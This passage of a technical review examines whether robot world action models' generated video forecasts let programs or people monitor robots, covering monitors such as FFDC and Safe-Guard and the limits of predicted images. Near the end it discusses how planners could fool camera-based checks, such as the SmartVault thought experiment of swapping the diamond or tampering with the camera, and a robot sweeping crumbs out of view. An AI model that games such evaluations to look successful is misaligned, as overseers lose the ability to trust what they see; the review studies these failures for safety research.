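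Cosmos Policy outputs predicted images and an estimate of how well the task will go. This estimate was above 0.5 for 79 percent of the 484 sequences verified as failures. It averaged 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for successful ones, so it didn't distinguish the two. On a suite of longer tasks, the estimate was almost always below 0.5, for successes and failures alike. The estimate hardly responds to the commands, and whether it is high or low depends on the suite, so "optimism" doesn't quite describe the problem.

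Those figures concern a number. Xu and colleagues tested predicted images, using Ctrl-World, a separate video simulator, and a real arm that had to pick up a cup and place it. They took 15 command sequences that failed and measured whether each predicted final image was closer to a recording of success or of failure. Thirteen were closer to success. A majority of the three human raters saw success in only 8 of the 15, so the automatic measure exaggerated the simulator's bias toward success.

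Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on spoiled sequences together with their real outcomes. After this training, the raters in the same test saw success in none of the 15. In LIBERO, the share of failing sequences with an estimate above 0.5 fell to between 30 and 43 percent, depending on the training run. The model from the main run, which reached 30 percent, also misclassified 38 percent of successful sequences as failures, compared with 31 percent for a model that received the same amount of further training on ordinary data.

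A simulator can also predict the correct outcome but misrepresent how it came about. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies inside seven learned simulators, so that each policy chose its next commands from generated images. They compared the failures with those of the same policies in RoboTwin itself. The rates of failure from bad planning or bad execution in the learned simulators differed from RoboTwin's by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points between two runs of RoboTwin.

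Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of similar scenes in which the same policy had sharply different success rates. The learned simulator underestimated the change in 95.2 percent of comparisons. For example, one policy's success rate at picking up and straightening a bottle fell from 100 percent to zero when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the simulators showed the policy improving, one showed no change, and the other two showed a drop of 20 percentage points.

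All three studies test how well models simulate the results of commands that come from elsewhere, so they measure futures conditioned on candidate commands, not a policy's own forecast. Cosmos Policy is a world action model, but Xu and colleagues tested it on commands it hadn't generated.

Some of the bias probably carries over to world action models, which are often built on the same video generators and learn from the same successful demonstrations. The generated videos also showed success before VERA's failures on basic tasks and before most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied.

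GreenWAM learned its RoboTwin tasks only from successful demonstrations, yet it correctly predicted 19 of 20 clean failures. Its short horizon probably helps, because a one-second forecast from a fresh image has little room to show a false success. Generating the video together with the commands may also help. The bias toward predicting success is therefore most worrying for long forecasts, unfamiliar scenes, and failures caused by something outside the policy, such as someone bumping the table.

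### False expectations and false aims

A mismatch between video and events can mean that the video showed the wrong outcome or the wrong aim. Suppose the video shows the gripper lifting a cup. If the arm goes to the cup and closes on it but the cup slips out, the video correctly showed what the robot was trying to do, but not the result. This is a *false expectation*. If the arm goes to the plate instead, the video showed a *false aim*.

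If a policy's grasps often slip, its videos could contain many false expectations and still be a good guide to its aims. Action-state consistency doesn't distinguish these errors from videos that show the wrong aim. A dropped cup rolling across the table may change more of the image than an arm picking up the wrong block. The more harmless mismatch can therefore get the worse score, and even a good score isn't always reassuring.

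| What the video shows | What the robot does | Consistency | What the video got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper lifts the cup | Closes on the cup, which slips out | Low | The aim, but not the outcome |
| Gripper lifts the cup | Goes to the plate | Low | Neither |
| Gripper lifts a distractor | Lifts the distractor | High | Both, though the robot is doing the wrong task |
| Arm barely moves | Barely moves | High | The outcome, but the aim isn't visible |

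The point at which events diverge from the generated video helps to identify the cause. If the arm follows the video until it touches the cup, and the cup then moves differently than the video showed, the policy probably had a false expectation about the cup. If the arm leaves its predicted path before touching anything, the policy may have translated a good video into the wrong commands, or the video may never have influenced the commands. Replacing the video and rerunning the policy would help to distinguish these two explanations. The robot's next action also helps to show what it intended. If the arm goes back for a dropped cup, it was probably trying to lift the cup the first time.

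### Comparing forecast and camera during execution

A robot can detect that its forecast has gone wrong before it reaches the end of a chunk. *When to Trust Imagination*, by Wang and colleagues, describes FFDC, a verifier that checks the forecast while the robot is moving. They added it to Motus, a world action model that they trained to generate up to 64 commands at a time along with predicted images. FFDC receives the latest camera image, the predicted images, the remaining commands and information about the instruction. From these it calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 that the remaining commands will work. If the confidence falls below 0.5, the robot drops those commands and generates a new plan.

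Each check takes 0.015 seconds because FFDC reuses what the policy has already computed and encodes only the new camera image. The researchers trained it on good command segments from demonstrations and successful runs, and on bad ones from failed runs and from demonstrations they had corrupted, for example by reversing the gripper commands.

On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the version with FFDC succeeded in 75.0 percent of attempts, compared with 61.7 percent for the same policy running all 64 commands without checks. It called the policy slightly more often, 6.60 times per task instead of 6.38. The gain was much smaller across the 50 RoboTwin tasks, where success rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent in clean scenes and from 87.4 to 88.2 percent in randomised ones.

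Simply replanning more often didn't work as well, so choosing when to continue a plan seems to matter as much as choosing when to stop. In RoboTwin, the same Motus policy did worse when it replanned after every 16 commands than when it ran all 64. Sidorov and colleagues found that GreenWAM's clean success dropped by 14.8 points when it replanned after 8 commands instead of 16.

Wang and colleagues also tried triggers based only on how similar the predicted and real images were, using either latents or pixels. Both lowered the average success rate below that of running all 64 commands unchecked. Two images can differ because of a shadow or a slightly different arm position that doesn't endanger the task. A cup that has turned a few degrees in the gripper can ruin the task but barely change the image.

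FFDC still relied on the predicted images. On five hard tasks in randomised scenes, the policy succeeded 76.4 percent of the time with the full verifier and 74.0 percent with no checks. When the researchers removed each kind of input from the verifier in turn, removing the predicted images hurt most, lowering success to 71.6 percent, below the rate with no checks. The forecast therefore contains information about whether a plan is failing, provided that a verifier has learned which differences between predicted and actual events matter.

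FFDC makes many mistakes. Its AUC for predicting episode failure was 0.786 over about 2,000 episodes. In matched runs without the verifier, 77.8 percent of the episodes in which it would have called for a new plan failed, as did 31.6 percent of those in which it would have let the robot continue. Its confidence is also a narrower measure than an inspector might want, because Wang and colleagues trained it to recognise commands that will work. It can therefore rightly let a robot continue when events no longer match the video in ways that don't affect the task.

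When FFDC triggers replanning, the policy replaces the old forecast with a new one. FAVOR, the system in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026), keeps the old forecast as a goal. It tries to make the scene match the forecast, as Anscombe's shopper makes the basket match the list. When its verifier raises an alarm, a vision-language model uses the predicted frame and the current camera image to write a short instruction such as "pick up the cup". The robot policy carries out the instruction and then resumes the task.

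FAVOR treats the mismatch as a false expectation, since restoring the predicted scene makes sense only if the prediction showed what the robot should have been doing. Detection worked very well, separating failed from successful episodes with an AUC of 0.992. Recovery raised success only slightly, from 97.85 to 98.10 percent on LIBERO and from 72.60 to 72.98 percent on LIBERO-Plus, where conditions are less familiar. If the robot was going for the wrong object, returning to the predicted frame would only restore the original mistake.

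Given the same camera image, FAVOR's base policy had nearly identical attention patterns whether it received the real instruction or an empty one. Qin and colleagues had to amplify the instruction's effect on the generated video before their corrections would work. A video from such a policy may mostly show what usually happens in similar scenes, regardless of the instruction.

A policy can also use past mismatches to choose among plans. *World-Coherent Decoding* describes a method that generates several futures, each with its own commands, and ranks them by the probability the video generator assigns them and by how directly the commands emerged from the denoising. It runs the commands from the top-ranked future, then measures the squared error between that future and the real one. After a bad forecast, it gives the video probability less weight in the ranking. An error twice the running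 average halves that weight.

Once it has collected enough errors, the method trains a small network to predict the error of a new future before the robot moves. In the main test, the base policy had seen few randomised scenes in training. The method raised its success rate in such scenes from 55.8 to 60.9 percent, with a gain of 16.4 points on the longest tasks. Collecting the errors requires no human labels or success detector, but background collapse is a risk here too. A future in which the arm stays still is easy to predict correctly, so choosing futures with small expected errors could favour plans in which very little happens.

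## Whether an inspector can use the generated future

A person or a program can inspect a generated future before the robot moves, but nearly all the evidence concerns programs. The best example is the system in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the outcome of each action chunk and checks that prediction in 32 milliseconds. It reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0 to 10.8 percent.

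### How WAtcher checks a movement

Each check has four steps:

1. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, nominally 0.96 seconds of movement.
2. The policy's own video branch imagines the outcome of that chunk. The software holds the 16 commands fixed and denoises the future latents in two steps. It decodes one frame for each of three cameras, showing the scene at the end of the chunk.
3. A separate small network, called Safe-Guard, scores the risk. It reads the current images, the imagined frames, the robot's joint positions and the commands.
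4. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot runs the chunk. Otherwise it keeps its gripper as it is and backs up towards the point where the last accepted chunk began. The policy then proposes a new chunk from a fresh image. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

Safe-Guard gives each command a risk $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and gives the chunk as a whole a risk $r_{\text{chunk}}$. The final score is the highest of these 17 numbers,

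$$\rho = \max(r_1, \dots, r_{16},\, r_{\text{chunk}}),$$

so one dangerous command is enough to stop the robot. The separate score for the whole chunk is there for hazards that build up gradually, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

The frames in step 2 are a candidate-conditioned future, which not every world action model can produce. The video branch must have access to the commands, and training must teach it to use them. Shan and colleagues did this by adding a small video-prediction term to the training of the action branch. Without that term, the generated frames were no more useful than a nominal future. The standard version of Fast-WAM can't produce a candidate-conditioned future because its video tokens can't attend to its action tokens, so it would generate the same future for every action chunk. The researchers used its joint variant instead, and Safe-Guard lowered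 that policy's hazardous trials from 25.8 to 11.3 percent.

Robot demonstrations contain few accidents, so Shan and colleagues caused some by altering expert movements, for example by aiming the gripper into the table or loosening its grip mid-movement, and recorded what happened. This gave them 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. The hazards include collisions, dropped objects, joints pushed to their limits and knives touching a person's hand.

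Safe-Guard never receives the instruction and doesn't count failing at the task as a hazard, so a robot that carefully puts the wrong block in the bowl would pass every check. Safe-Guard therefore tests whether a program can use a generated future to predict accidents, which is narrower than recognising what the robot is trying to do.

### What the imagined frames add

To find out how much the frames help, Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different kinds of future and compared its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hazardous chunks it caught and the share of safe chunks it accepted. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure.

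| Future that Safe-Guard reads | Balanced accuracy on chunks made from demonstrations (%) | On the policy's own proposals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 80.2 |
| Nominal future | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Arm drawn at its final commanded position, no physics | 86.5 | 81.7 |
| Candidate-conditioned, from a separate world model | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| Candidate-conditioned, from the policy's video branch | 89.7 | 85.3 |
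| Same, with the arm greyed out | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| True future, from the simulator | 93.6 | 89.9 |

In the first column, the candidate-conditioned future adds 4.8 points and the nominal future adds only 1.1. But many of the chunks used for that column are altered demonstrations, and the nominal future shows what the policy itself would do. If the alteration sends the gripper into the table, the nominal future may still show an ordinary reach.

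The second column avoids this mismatch, but the nominal future adds only 0.9 points there, compared with 5.1 for the candidate-conditioned future. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because Safe-Guard was trained on the altered chunks. The nominal future was often a poor guide to those chunks, so Safe-Guard had probably learned to give it little weight.

Running the policy with each version of Safe-Guard is a better test, because it measures accidents. Shan and colleagues did this in 400 trials on four simulated tasks, using the same starting scenes each time. They set the thresholds so that every version rejected about 7 percent of chunks, since a monitor could otherwise look better just by stopping the robot more often.

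| Monitor | Hazardous trials (%) | Trials out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 108 |
| Safe-Guard without a future | 16.8 | 67 |
| Safe-Guard with the nominal future | 14.8 | 59 |
| Safe-Guard with the candidate-conditioned future | 10.8 | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from a monitor that received no generated future. The nominal future prevented hazards in only eight more trials, which could be chance. The candidate-conditioned future prevented them in another 16. An earlier version of Safe-Guard produced the same ordering in the same scenes, with 65 hazardous trials without a future, 56 with the nominal future and 39 with the candidate-conditioned one. The monitor given the nominal future was again trained on altered chunks, so one trained on the policy's own proposals might benefit more from that future.

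The more useful generated future here came from running the video branch a second time, after the commands were chosen, to predict what those commands would do. People who talk about watching a robot's plan usually mean the nominal future instead.

Safe-Guard also relies much more on the commands than on the imagined frames. On a separate set of 300 test questions, its balanced accuracy fell by 10.9 points when the researchers swapped in imagined frames from an unrelated case, and by 36.8 points when they swapped the commands. A human inspector can learn little from a list of 16 sets of joint positions, and so would lose the input the program relies on most.

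### Why drops gain more than collisions

The candidate-conditioned future raised balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for drops and slips, from 79.6 to 87.5 percent, but by only 2.6 points for contacts. The commands alone are enough to predict most collisions, since they specify where the arm will go. A geometric check given the exact shape of every object reached 90.2 percent on contacts without using a generated future, but only 51.3 percent on drops, barely better than guessing, because the path of the arm doesn't show whether the grip will hold.

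*Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) bases a video model on the same division. Its system, Doppel, renders the robot's future positions from the arm's known geometry, and the video model predicts how the surroundings respond, including whether a grasp stays stable.

The version of Safe-Guard with the arm greyed out supports this explanation. It kept three-quarters of the gain from the imagined frames, so most of the useful information was in the objects. Someone watching the arm to see where it is going would be looking at the part of the picture that is least useful to Safe-Guard.

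Some accidents happen after a one-second forecast ends. In 12 of the 39 trials that remained hazardous with the earlier version of Safe-Guard, a chunk it had accepted led to a hazardous event after the chunk ended. Nine of these events were losses of support, such as an object tipping over after the gripper let go of it. In a smaller test, even a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the chunks that would cause a hazard while they ran, left 3.8 percent of trials hazardous.

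Shan and colleagues also staged hazards for a real arm, with a bottle in its path, a cup near the edge of the table, or an approach aimed too low. Without a monitor, 43 of 60 runs ended in a hazard. Safe-Guard cut this to 13 without imagined frames and to 6 with them. It raised false alarms in 3 of 60 runs without a hazard.

The frames Safe-Guard used were probably too blurry for a person to interpret. It read a frame 1.07 seconds ahead, and the sample frames from this robot lose detail after about 0.3 seconds. By one second they show at most the rough layout and the pose of the arm. These samples are nominal futures, but the candidate-conditioned frames come from the same video branch and are likely to blur in much the same way. A program trained on thousands of such frames can still learn what a particular smear means.

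### New tasks and rival monitors

Safe-Guard scored 92.1 percent on new scenes from tasks it had trained on, but only 75.9 percent on four tasks it hadn't. The policy had learned from demonstrations of those four tasks, so a task new to both Safe-Guard and the policy would probably be even harder. On the four tasks, the monitor still reduced hazardous trials from 29.8 to 17.3 percent, while the version without imagined frames reduced them to 21.8 percent.

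Shan and colleagues warn that sharing a video branch between the policy and the monitor is another weakness. If that branch can't generate video of a certain kind of accident, the policy may output the movement that causes it and Safe-Guard may accept it.

On the 300 questions, Safe-Guard scored 94.2 percent, while GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of ten general-purpose AI models that can read images, scored 73.0 percent. But the general-purpose models were given only the current images, with the joint positions and commands as text. They saw no imagined frames and had no examples to learn from.

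The three strongest models scored 2.5 to 3.0 points higher when the researchers gave them the imagined frames. The frames helped partly by showing that many releases were harmless. GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly flagged 49 percent of the safe releases without the frames and 38 percent with them. GPT-6-Astra reached 81.0 percent when it was also given a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few solved examples.

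On 200 cases from the four new tasks, GPT-6-Astra with all these inputs scored 74.4 percent and Safe-Guard scored 77.0 percent. GPT-6-Astra caught 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with 36 for Safe-Guard, but it also flagged 27 percent of the safe chunks, compared with 9 percent for Safe-Guard. Much of Safe-Guard's lead therefore seems to come from training on the same tasks and kinds of accident as the test.

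Shan and colleagues also trained a probe to detect danger from the internal activations of the policy's action branch. It scored 81.8 percent on familiar tasks and 66.4 percent on new ones, about 10 points below Safe-Guard both times. Safe-Guard also takes the camera images and commands as input, so its lead doesn't show that imagined frames are better than activations for detecting danger. On chunks made from demonstrations, the probe scored 79.1 percent and Safe-Guard with imagined frames scored 89.7 percent. Safe-Guard without any future still scored 84.9 percent, so more than half of that gap doesn't come from the imagined frames.

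Other monitors don't use a generated future. In *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small network reads a larger model's internal activations and rejects weak action chunks before the robot runs them. This check raised average success on LIBERO from 30.8 to 37.6 percent.

### Turning a predicted outcome into words

An inspector may want to judge more than safety. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system that describes predicted outcomes in words. The robot's policy generates many ways to do a task, and the software groups them into six. A world model predicts the latents for each over the next 64 steps, or about four seconds. A vision-language model trained on hand-written descriptions turns each prediction into a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", then selects the option that best suits the instruction.

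The descriptions were correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a model with the same training that received the commands but no predicted future. With FOREWARN choosing, the robot picked up a cup as the user wanted in 80 percent of trials, up from 30 percent.

FOREWARN describes outcomes in words, so it can apply a standard it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues added to the cup instruction that the handle was covered with oil, which made the rim the right place to grasp. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80 percent of trials. A classifier trained to recognise success under the old instruction fell from 80 percent to zero.

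Wu and colleagues also decoded the predictions into images and showed them to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. It described 35 percent of them correctly, compared with 52 percent for images of the real outcomes. GPT-4o is an old model, and its lack of training makes the comparison with FOREWARN uneven. Still, its errors on real images show that the quality of the predicted images can't explain all of its mistakes. GPT-4o often missed details such as whether the gripper was holding a bag of crisps by the edge or by the middle, where it might crush them.

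These methods differ enormously in speed:

| Inspector | Reads a predicted future? | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | Yes | 0.03 s |
| Pre-VLA | No | 0.18 s |
| Vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on Safe-Guard's data | Yes | 0.20 s |
| FOREWARN | Yes | 3.7 s for six options |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with all inputs | Yes | 21–48 s (medians) |

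The general-purpose models are the most flexible of these inspectors, but they are far too slow to check a robot that picks a new chunk of actions every second. They could review a plan for a whole task before it starts, or study the frames after an accident.

### What people can read from a robot

Studies with people are scarce, and some work that looks relevant involved no participants. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, explained the choices of simple game-playing agents through what they call intended outcomes. Such an agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method adds a "belief map" $H$, which records how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there. Training updates both together, so that the expected visits, multiplied by their rewards $R$, add up to the value:

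$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\, R(s',a').$$

The agent chooses by comparing values, so the map shows which expected outcomes made an action look good. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the map from the values afterwards. If two routes are both worth 2, an inspector can't tell from the values which one the agent expects to take. In blackjack, a badly trained agent's map showed that the agent overestimated the risk of going bust, which explained why it stopped drawing cards too early.

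This ties the forecast to the choice more closely than a generated video does, but the exact guarantee holds only for agents that store their values in a table, not for neural networks. Yau and colleagues read the maps themselves, so their work doesn't show whether anyone else would understand them.

Researchers have tested how people interpret the movements of real robots. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* explains that people infer a partner's goal from its movement and also infer its movement from a known goal. Legible motion makes the goal easy to infer, while predictable motion matches the movement people expect for a known goal. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) supported the researchers' prediction that these two properties can conflict.

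Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot is reaching for the left one. The predictable movement is a straight reach, which looks almost the same for either cup until near the end. Swinging out to the left early would be more legible but less predictable. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novices could read a robot's goal better when it exaggerated its movements like this, but too much exaggeration confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

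A video generator trained on ordinary demonstrations tends to show the straight reach. A one-second clip of a three-second reach may end before the viewer can tell which cup the arm is heading for, even if every frame is accurate.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether people can predict what robots will do, though it did not use video. Thirty-nine people saw how simulated robots moved around a small grid, then predicted the robots' routes in new layouts. Some also had to explain their answers or correct a wrong route, but neither exercise made a significant difference to their predictions. People did much better with a robot whose trade-offs were clear than with one whose trade-offs were closely balanced, so the difficulty of the policy mattered more than the way it was taught.

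A search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 in which people predicted a robot's behaviour from its generated video. The raters who watched Zhao and colleagues' misleading videos came closest, but they were asked to judge what the video showed, not to predict what the robot would do.

A proper trial would give one group the camera image and the instruction, and give another group the generated clip as well. Both groups would predict which object the robot was about to touch and whether anything would go wrong. The difference in accuracy between the groups would measure what the clip adds for a person, as Shan and colleagues measured it for Safe-Guard. Including some misleading clips would show whether people trust them too much.

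### One clip every second

Even if people turn out to be good at reading these clips, they would have many to watch. A robot that generates one-second chunks one at a time produces 3,600 clips in an hour of movement. WAtcher's policy proposed about 24 chunks per trial, each from a fresh camera image, so a viewer couldn't watch the next clip while the arm was still carrying out the current chunk.

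Suppose the viewer needs one second to watch a clip and another to decide. The robot then moves for one second in every three, so a 24-second task would take 72 seconds and require 24 separate approvals.

Very few of those approvals would matter. In one set of 400 trials, Shan and colleagues replayed every proposed chunk and found that 178 out of 9,936 were hazardous, or 1.8 percent. At that rate, an hour of movement would contain about 64 hazardous clips and more than 3,500 harmless ones. They also counted unintended contacts of little more than one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, as hazards, and a supervisor wouldn't care about many of these.

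A program could pick out the clips worth seeing. In the same trials, Safe-Guard rejected 82.0 percent of the hazardous chunks and 5.3 percent of the safe ones. The share of its alarms that were real was therefore

$$\frac{0.820 \times 0.018}{0.820 \times 0.018 + 0.053 \times 0.982} \approx 0.22.$$

Over an hour of movement, this would mean about 240 alarms, or one every 15 seconds, of which about 53 would be real. Another 12 hazardous chunks would go ahead without the person seeing them. A false alarm currently makes the robot retreat for 1.4 seconds on average, so a person who takes two seconds to overrule it would slow the robot down.

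Longer clips would reduce the number of decisions. With five-second clips, the viewer would have to approve 720 per hour of movement instead of 3,600. But the robot would then have to run for five seconds without replanning, or replan along the way and carry out movements the viewer hadn't approved.

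## What a predicted image leaves out

If engineers solve every problem described so far, the video determines the robot's commands, the arm follows the video, the scene turns out as predicted, and a supervisor has time to watch. The supervisor knows what the camera will show, but may still not know what will happen or what the robot is trying to achieve.

### A vault with a fake diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the best-known example of a prediction that is accurate but misleading. In this thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for action sequences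 whose predicted footage the second model rates highly, and runs one.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage and the later real footage would then both show a diamond on its pedestal, even though the original diamond is gone. The search makes this outcome more likely than chance would, because a fooled camera produces the footage that people rate highly.

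A robot could do something similar without understanding what a camera is. Suppose a planner has to clear a table, and it picks the commands for which the table looks emptiest in the last predicted frame. Sweeping crumbs onto the floor, out of the camera's view, would score as well as collecting them.

Something similar already happens in training. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) improves robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a video model, rewarding a policy when the generated video shows success. In one of the paper's examples, the video shows a successful grasp, but the same attempt fails on the real robot. Training on such videos reinforces the commands that produced the false success. Unlike the SmartVault's prediction, this one is wrong, but both systems select actions for how they look on screen.

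For an arm that plans a second or two ahead, adding cameras seems good enough, since a second camera would show the crumbs. This works less well as robots plan further ahead. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are a good idea, but they don't want to depend on them, because sophisticated enough plans might get around any set of sensors. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

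Christiano and colleagues would rather use the predictor's internal state, which must contain some information about the tampering for it to predict what the camera would show afterwards. They consider training a "reporter" to answer questions from that state, using cases where people know the right answers. But a reporter could pass this training either by using the information in the predictor's internal state about what happened or by giving the answers that a person watching the footage would believe. These answers differ only when the footage would mislead a person, and the training data doesn't include those cases.

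Some evidence suggests that video generators contain information that doesn't appear in their videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Probes on the inner layers of the best of three generators were right 81.27 percent of the time, while probes on the compressed video did no better than guessing. Yet such generators produce videos that break the same physical laws. Recognising an impossible clip is also very different from reporting that someone has tampered with a camera.

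### Facts the camera can't see

An image may not show important properties of an ordinary object, even when nobody has tampered with it. An opaque bottle looks the same full or empty, and a hot pan can look like a cold one. Weight usually becomes visible once something pushes the object. Heat may never become visible to an ordinary camera, so a predicted video of a robot handing someone a hot pan could be accurate in every frame without showing that the person gets burned.

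Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built a benchmark from 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off another, such as a row of falling dominoes. They then made variants of the scenes by changing one object at a time. In some variants they deleted, moved or resized the object, which alters the first frame. In others they changed only its mass, which leaves the first frame identical, and ran the simulation again to see the outcome. A video that correctly predicts the original scene can therefore be wrong for a variant in which the object is heavier.

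In one test, nine video generators were given 225 pairs of scenes, 75 of which differed only in mass. The text prompt stated the changed attribute, so the models had the information that the picture lacked. All nine still did poorly at changing the motion to suit the new scene. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical when they should have differed, and others differed in the wrong way. Part of the problem is general weakness, since the models also did badly on the unaltered scenes. On average, their motion overlapped with the correct motion in place and time by only 0.043, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the nine was a robot policy, but a robot with only a camera has even less information, because it isn't told the mass.

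*State World Models* (2026) isolates the same problem with pairs of game-like scenes that share a first frame, a script of actions and a set of rules. The scenes in each pair differ in one hidden value, which changes the ending. A vision-language model checks each first frame eight times for visible signs of that value, and any frame that reveals it is regenerated. No generator can predict both endings correctly from the first frame alone.

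Force is partly visible in images. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) separates three tasks: detecting contact, tracking changes in force, and recovering how large the force is. A supervisor who wants to know whether a gripper will crush an egg needs the size of the force, which a video that shows only contact doesn't provide. *HiTac-WAM* (2026) notes that the timing of contact, the spread of pressure and the start of a slip may leave only weak or delayed traces in images, so a good grasp can look like a failed one.

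The gripper's fingers can also hide the point of contact just as they close, and only the later lift shows whether they hold the object (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *GroundedDream*). A clip that ends before the lift doesn't show whether the grasp worked. An inspector also can't assume that the generator keeps track of objects that are out of view. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes video predictors losing moving objects while they are hidden, though this may happen only in synthetic scenes.

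Other sensors can fill in some of this. HiTac-WAM adds a forecast of touch to each proposed action. The system in *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) keeps an explicit estimate of an object's hidden physical properties and updates it by touching the object. Both additions help the robot, and a program could check them. But the main attraction of video for a human supervisor is that anyone can watch it, whereas a map of predicted finger pressures takes training to read. Each extra sensor also covers only a danger that someone anticipated.

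### One video, several goals

Suppose one robot policy takes a mug to the sink and another puts it on a shelf just above the sink. For the first two seconds, both reach for, grasp and lift the mug in the same way. A clip of the first 1.6 seconds, the length of one DreamZero chunk, is identical for the two, so a viewer can't tell from it which policy is running.

A longer forecast would show the arm turning towards the sink or the shelf, but forecasts get less accurate as they get longer. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, extending the video from 128 frames to 512 roughly doubled the image error of their own video model, from 0.047 to 0.091 on a scale of perceived difference. The end of a long clip also doesn't determine what the robot will do, because a later clip may replace it and show the shelf instead of the sink.

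Even a perfect video of the whole task can fit several goals. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a *reward function* $R$, which gives a value to each state the world could be in. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. It states that a behaviour $\pi$ is the best way to pursue $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

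$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, and $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The inequality requires that the agent could never do better by taking $a$ for one step and then returning to the observed behaviour.

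Many different reward functions can satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Doubling every reward also preserves the inequalities, but this is harmless because the goal stays the same. The ambiguity matters to an inspector when the possible goals would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square, $x$. It may be that only $x$ has a reward, or that another square, $y$, has a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. The two goals produce the same path from every starting square, so even a complete set of accurate videos from this maze couldn't separate them. Moving the walls does separate them, because the agent goes to $y$ in a maze where $x$ is at least 11 steps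 away and $y$ at most 4.

An inspector could do the same with a robot by editing the scene and generating a new video. Amin and Singh prove that this can work with few experiments if the experimenter can rearrange the world completely. For a world of 100 states, their method needs fewer than 20 experiments to estimate every reward to within a tenth of the full range. A single maze is much less informative. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids with rewards from 0 to 10, even the best single-maze method they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square's reward.

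The proof's assumptions don't hold for someone inspecting a robot. Some of its experiments require an action that could take the agent from any state to any other, as if a mug could jump from the table to the shelf. The proof also requires that the agent always behave optimally, which learned policies don't, and that the observer see what it would do in every state.

Testing edited scenes also takes time. If each scene took 350 milliseconds, as a chunk does on the slower version of DreamZero, 20 scenes would take 7 seconds, more than four times as long as the movement in the chunk. The inspector could usefully run this test before the robot goes into service, but that is different from watching the plan for the movement about to happen.

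Changing the instruction takes less work because the picture stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. If the arm goes out of its way to hit a cup whether someone asks for a plate, a spoon or a napkin, hitting the cup is probably one of its goals. But a new instruction is also supposed to change the robot's goal, so this method can find goals that persist across instructions, not the particular purpose behind one movement.

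Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that we often don't need to settle on one reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. A supervisor who only has to approve the next second of movement can let the robot lift a mug without knowing whether it will put the mug in the sink or on the shelf. But the supervisor would need to know more before leaving the robot alone for an hour or sending it into a house it has never seen.

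### One sample of many futures

Video generators start from random noise, so the same scene and instruction can produce different videos. Suppose that 5 percent of a policy's possible futures are harmful, perhaps because the arm swings through the place where someone's hand is. A supervisor who looks at one video will see a harmless future 95 percent of the time. With $n$ independent samples, the chance that all of them look harmless is $0.95^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful future, the supervisor needs

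$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

which means 59 samples. For rarer harms, the number is about 3 divided by the probability, so a harm with a 1 percent chance takes 299 samples and one with a 0.1 percent chance takes 2,995. The calculation also assumes that the generator shows harm as often as it would really occur. If a bias towards success halves the share of harmful videos, the 59 samples become 119.

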